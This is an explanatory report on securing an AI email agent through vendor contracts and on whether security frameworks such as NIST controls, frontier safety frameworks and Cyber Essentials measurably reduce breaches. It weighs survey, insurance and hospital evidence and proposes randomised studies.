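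The bank also has to use the 30 days, which include about 20 working days, enough to run 19,200 emails through both models. Staff need to read only the emails on which the models disagree. If that is 3% of them, staff have 576 to check, which would take about 19 hours at two minutes each. This check would miss mistakes that both models make, but the bank already has those mistakes with its current model.

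Deletion is the hardest obligation to prove. The auditor can search the live system and try to restore a backup, but can't show that nobody kept a copy on a laptop. The vendor should list each place that held the data and the date the last backup will expire. If backups last 90 days, a certificate signed on the first day can only promise that they will be deleted, so the bank should ask for a second one after the 90 days.

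None of these terms fully protects the bank against a large loss, because vendors usually limit their liability. Suppose the bank pays $60,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If an intruder at the vendor falsified all 200,000 records, repairing them would cost $2 million, and the bank could recover at most 3% of that. A higher cap would help, but a small customer is unlikely to get one.

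The bank may do better with modest fixed payments for missed deadlines, such as $1,000 for every hour that a support session runs past the 15-minute limit. It could claim them after a failed drill, before any theft. The amount should be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts in some countries refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a punishment.

If the vendor will negotiate only two or three terms, the bank should probably choose the ones on model changes, suspension and incident notice, which it can test without entering the vendor's premises. An audit report can cover part of the other terms if its scope includes the support subcontractor.

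### Comparing promises with performance

Contracts with strict terms may be associated with better security simply because careful vendors are more willing to sign them. To test whether the terms themselves make a difference, a large buyer could vary them at random. GSA might take 200 similar new orders and require notice of violations within 72 hours in a random half and "prompt" notice in the rest. With the contractors' general consent, testers would then plant a harmless violation in each supply chain, such as a test document in a data store where it didn't belong, and record when the agency heard about it.

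If contractors typically took three days to report a violation with the deadline and ten without it, that would refute critics who say the wording makes no difference. If both groups took ten days, buyers would do better to use their bargaining power to get technical controls. The testers should also count the violations that nobody reported, because measuring only delays would leave out contractors that failed to detect a violation.

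There is a simpler way to check whether contract terms flow down to subcontractors. Somebody could pick 100 subcontractors two steps below the main contractor, ask each for the terms it signed, and then ask the engineer on duty what to do after a breach. If 90 could produce the terms but only 30 of the engineers knew about the 72-hour deadline, the terms would have been passed down without reaching most of the engineers who have to act on them.

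Even without an experiment, GSA will soon have useful evidence from the seven-day notices it receives. It could publish how many arrive and how long after each model change. Developers update their models often, and some updates make a model worse at something. If a year passed with thousands of orders and hardly any notices, the most likely explanation would be that contractors weren't checking the updates.

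## Whether following a framework makes a platform safer

Suppose the bank has spent money and staff time applying NIST's controls to its mail agent, reading its vendor's audit report and negotiating the contract terms it wanted. Its directors will want to know whether a break-in is now less likely. Little research measures this, and most of it concerns ordinary computer systems.

### The sceptics' case and the defenders' reply

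Sceptics argue that frameworks mainly give companies a reason to produce documents. An assessor can read a revocation policy in an hour, but a revocation drill takes a morning and may interrupt the service. Before an audit, a security manager therefore tends to put staff time into the documents the assessor will read. If the manager has 100 days of staff time and spends 60 on audit evidence, 40 are left for patching and finding forgotten keys.

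Certified companies still suffer break-ins. LiteLLM was advertising two certifications when malware turned up in its release. Certification may not even guarantee basic security. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 certification but not the government's own Cyber Essentials certificate. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls, which cover measures like firewalls and security updates. The sample is small, but all of these organisations had passed the much more elaborate ISO 27001 assessment.

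Certificates can also go out of date quickly. *sec-certs* (2023) lists the criticism that a product certificate is valid only for a fixed configuration. An AI vendor may change its configuration several times a year.

Defenders of frameworks reply that prevented breaches can't be observed. Suppose 1,000 firms adopt a framework that cuts each one's annual chance of a serious breach from 4% to 2%. About 20 of them will suffer a breach that year instead of about 40, and journalists can truthfully report that all 20 followed the framework, but they can't identify the 20 that avoided a breach because of it. A single firm won't notice the improvement either, because it would go from one breach every 25 years, on average, to one every 50.

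The defenders are right about this, but a seller of useless certificates could make the same argument. To find out whether a framework makes platforms safer, researchers have to compare firms that follow it with similar firms that don't.

### What AI developers commit to in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of AI companies' own frameworks, but it doesn't test whether following them makes a platform safer. It scores the documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, including the theft of their models. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every framework on each from 0% to 100%. A firm, detailed commitment scored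 higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The last column below gives the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Highest company | Best of the 12 on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk identification** | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
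| **Risk analysis and evaluation** | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| **Risk treatment** | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| **Risk governance** | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. The gap between 20% and 75% suggests most companies could improve a lot by copying commitments a competitor has already made.

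The scores depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count. They call their benchmark aspirational, so a low score doesn't mean a company is worse than the rest of its industry. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the study scored.

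More importantly, Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments and did not examine practice. A company would score zero on internal audit if its framework never mentioned its excellent audit team, and could score well by promising yearly audits it never held. They give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They also didn't judge whether a promised process was any good, so a company could get credit for a safety threshold set too high to catch anything.

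The study suggests that closing the gap between the median and the best commitments could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk, which the study was not designed to test. It is better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to. That matters in California, where the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a breach is hard to show if the framework commits the developer to very little.

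### Surveys of AI security and incidents

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted between August and December 2025, found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of that group had security practices for managing the risks of AI, though some were only considering AI and may not have needed any yet. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* states that the survey uses random probability sampling, so its results should roughly represent British businesses.

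Overall, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, mostly phishing. The headline results don't separate attacks on AI systems from the rest. Of the businesses affected, 40% reported their most disruptive incident to somebody outside the organisation, so a study that relied on public reports would miss most of these incidents.

People usually quote IBM's yearly breach report for figures on attacks on AI systems. *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that more than 20% of organisations had a breach that targeted an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier in *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025). The most common causes in 2026 were badly configured cloud services and compromised connections, applications or plug-ins, at 27% each. This supports NIST's view that much of AI security is ordinary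 security.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, which IBM sponsored and analysed. IBM sells security products and advertises some of them below the findings on the same page.

The sample was 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. In the previous edition, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), IBM acknowledged that its sampling wasn't scientific and that nobody could calculate a margin of error, and it believed the sample leaned towards organisations with more mature security programmes. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that each edition studies different organisations. Some of the rise from 13% to over 20% may therefore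 reflect who took part.

### The missing firms

Even with a perfect sample of breached firms, finding that 92% lacked access controls wouldn't show that the controls prevent breaches. If 100 of 1,000 firms with AI platforms suffered a breach in a year, and 92 of them lacked the controls, the controls' apparent effect would depend on how common they were among the other 900 firms.

| Firms without the control | Breached without it | Breached with it | What the control appears to do |
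|---|---|---|---|
| **920 of 1,000** | 92 of 920 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | Nothing |
| **500 of 1,000** | 92 of 500 (18.4%) | 8 of 500 (1.6%) | Prevent most breaches |
| **980 of 1,000** | 92 of 980 (9.4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | Attract attackers |

A newspaper could print the same headline in all three cases: "92% of breached firms lacked the control".

IBM publishes one figure that allows a partial comparison. Of the 602 organisations it studied, 40%, or about 241, used access controls on AI models and data. If 21% had an AI-related breach, that is about 126 organisations, of which 8%, or about ten, had proper controls. On these numbers, about 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 32% of those without.

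That is a big difference, but there are three reasons to treat it with caution. IBM may have used a stricter definition for "proper" controls than for the 40%. People who have just suffered an AI-related breach are also more likely to describe their controls as inadequate. And all 602 organisations had suffered some kind of breach, so the comparison leaves out firms that had none.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

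Insurers have better data, because they know which customers had losses. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has certified organisations since 2014 in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates. At the basic level, the organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. The higher level adds independent testing.

Organisations certified under Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer insurance claims than others with the same policy, according to figures for 2022 that DSIT quotes. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* and NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* now put the figure at 92%. In a 2024 speech, published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said "we can now prove" that the scheme has benefits.

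The data don't prove that following a framework makes a platform safer, because careful firms are probably more likely to get certified. Suppose 500 careful firms each have a 2% chance of a claim in a year and 500 careless firms each have a 20% chance. Nine in ten careful firms get the certificate, as do one in ten careless ones, and it has no effect on security. The certified firms would still make about 19 claims, 79% fewer than the roughly 91 made by the uncertified firms.

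That result requires a fairly extreme assumption, that careful firms are ten times safer than careless ones, and a gap of 92% would need an even bigger difference. So the controls probably account for part of the gap, though nobody can tell from these figures how much. Certified firms may also be unusual in other ways. The Record reported in 2024 that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, or under 1%, held a certificate.

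DSIT's evaluation doesn't settle whether certification makes organisations safer. It compared survey answers from 606 current or former certificate holders with those from 516 organisations that had never had a certificate, but it didn't try to measure how many attacks succeeded. Most holders were confident that the controls protected them, but organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own protection, so confidence is a poor measure of security. Holders also thought they would probably have adopted the controls without certification.

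DSIT also cites a 2015 finding by Such and colleagues that the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities exposed to the internet. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) describes how their 2019 paper reached a similar figure, 98.5%. They picked 200 real vulnerabilities at random and worked out how the controls would have protected four imaginary companies, assuming prompt patching, though real companies often patch late. Attackers also don't choose vulnerabilities at random.

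An insurer could make a better comparison between certified firms and uncertified ones that have the same controls, to see what the certificate adds. In the 2025/2026 British survey, 24% of businesses said they had controls in all five areas, but only 5% held the certificate. Insurance claims from firms that got certified because government contracts required it would be especially informative, since those firms may be closer to average in how careful they are than firms that volunteered. In DSIT's evaluation, 35% of certificate holders said this requirement was their main reason for first getting certified.

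All of this concerns ordinary computer systems. The five areas would cover the bank's mail server and the agent's account, but not instructions hidden in an email.

### Studies that allow for careful firms

Some researchers, mostly studying American hospitals, have tried to remove the effect of carefulness. Temple University (2025) describes a study of more than 3,000 hospitals between 2010 and 2015, some of which joined exchanges for sharing patient records. An exchange may make its members more attractive to attackers, but it also imposes security policies and technical monitoring on them. The researchers matched hospitals that joined with similar ones that didn't, and compared how breaches changed over time in the two groups. They also used the share of hospitals in the region that had joined, which affects whether a hospital joins. This method requires assuming that the share doesn't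 affect the hospital's own breaches in any other way.

Joining an exchange reduced a hospital's likelihood of a breach. This is much better evidence than the insurance figures, although a hospital that joins gets both a set of rules and partners who will complain if it ignores those rules.

The benefit may depend on how mature an organisation's operations already are. In other research on US healthcare, compliance improved security at organisations with less mature operations but made no difference at more mature ones. Hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but didn't improve further the next year. Their accidental internal breaches rose before they fell. If the same is true of AI platforms, a framework would help a ten-person firm with no security programme more than a large bank.

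An audit can also be useful as a warning, whether or not it prevents anything. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) projects that companies with negative reports have about 8.5% more breaches than similar companies with clean ones, so a buyer would learn only a little from a negative report.

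Errors can also run the other way. Woods and Böhme found in *SoK* that simple statistics can link higher security spending with more break-ins, because the firms that attackers target most also spend the most. The British survey has the same pattern. Among large businesses, 76% have a formal incident response plan and 69% noticed a breach or attack. Among those with fewer than ten staff, the figures are 21% and 42%. This does not mean that having a plan causes attacks.

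Comparing a firm with its own past avoids some of these problems. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) includes case studies of organisations in the six months before and after they adopted a set of controls, and reports fewer incidents and faster responses afterwards. But firms often buy security after an unusually bad six months, and the next six months would probably have been better anyway.

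*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reviewed 18 field studies, 11 of them from industry, and concluded that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has one. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, cut the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh studied whole organisations, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in claims of the 11 controls tested, possibly because organisations don't apply it to every account. The review's findings support the case for revocation drills.

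None of these studies is about AI platforms, and AISI's December network test suggests that attackers have changed since the data for most of them was collected. Government audits could eventually provide some of the missing evidence. US inspectors general already review each federal agency's information security every year and test a sample of its systems. If they recorded which systems used AI, researchers could compare the audit results with the incidents that agencies later reported.

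### A study of 2,400 AI platforms

A lottery is the cleanest way to separate the effect of a framework from the effect of the kind of firm that adopts it. A government could offer firms that run AI agents free help with adopting a framework, accept 2,400 applicants, and randomly choose half to get the help now and half to get it a year later. Careful firms would be split roughly equally between the two groups. Researchers should compare all the firms in each group, including those that never finish adopting the framework, because the firms that finish are probably the careful ones.

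A study of whether adopting a framework reduces serious breaches has to be large because such breaches are rare. If adoption cut the share of firms breached each year from 4% to 2%, researchers would need about 1,140 firms that adopted the framework and as many that didn't for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Every firm would have to report incidents using the same form and definition. For instance, firms could report any unauthorized action taken through an AI system's account, when it began and when they noticed it. Even so, a framework that improves logging will help firms notice more breaches. In two groups of 1,200 firms, those with the framework might have 24 breaches and those without it 48. If the first group noticed 75% of its breaches and the second 25%, they would report 18 and 12, and the framework would appear to make things worse.

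Testers could correct for this by planting harmless incidents. If firms with the framework found 75 out of 100 and the others found 25, the researchers could divide the reported totals by those rates to recover the actual totals of 24 and 48. This would work only if real incidents were about as hard to notice as the planted ones.

The same testers could measure revocation delay and log completeness, ideally without knowing which group a firm belonged to. Measuring these outcomes would require far fewer firms. If 80% of firms with the framework cut off an agent within 15 minutes and 50% of the others did, about 40 firms in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, and the results would be ready in weeks. The researchers would still have to check over the following years whether firms with shorter delays and fuller logs lost less when attackers got in, because the framework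 might only have improved their test results.

If no government will run a lottery, researchers could match firms by size, sector, number of agents, type of data and past incidents. Matching can't account for differences that no database records, such as how conscientious a security manager is. A regulator that introduced a requirement in stages, region by region, would get closer to a lottery.

Insurers could start soonest, because they already know which customers hold a certificate and which have made claims. They would have to add a few questions to the application form, such as which AI agents the firm runs, what those agents can change, and how long access lasted after it was revoked in the most recent drill.
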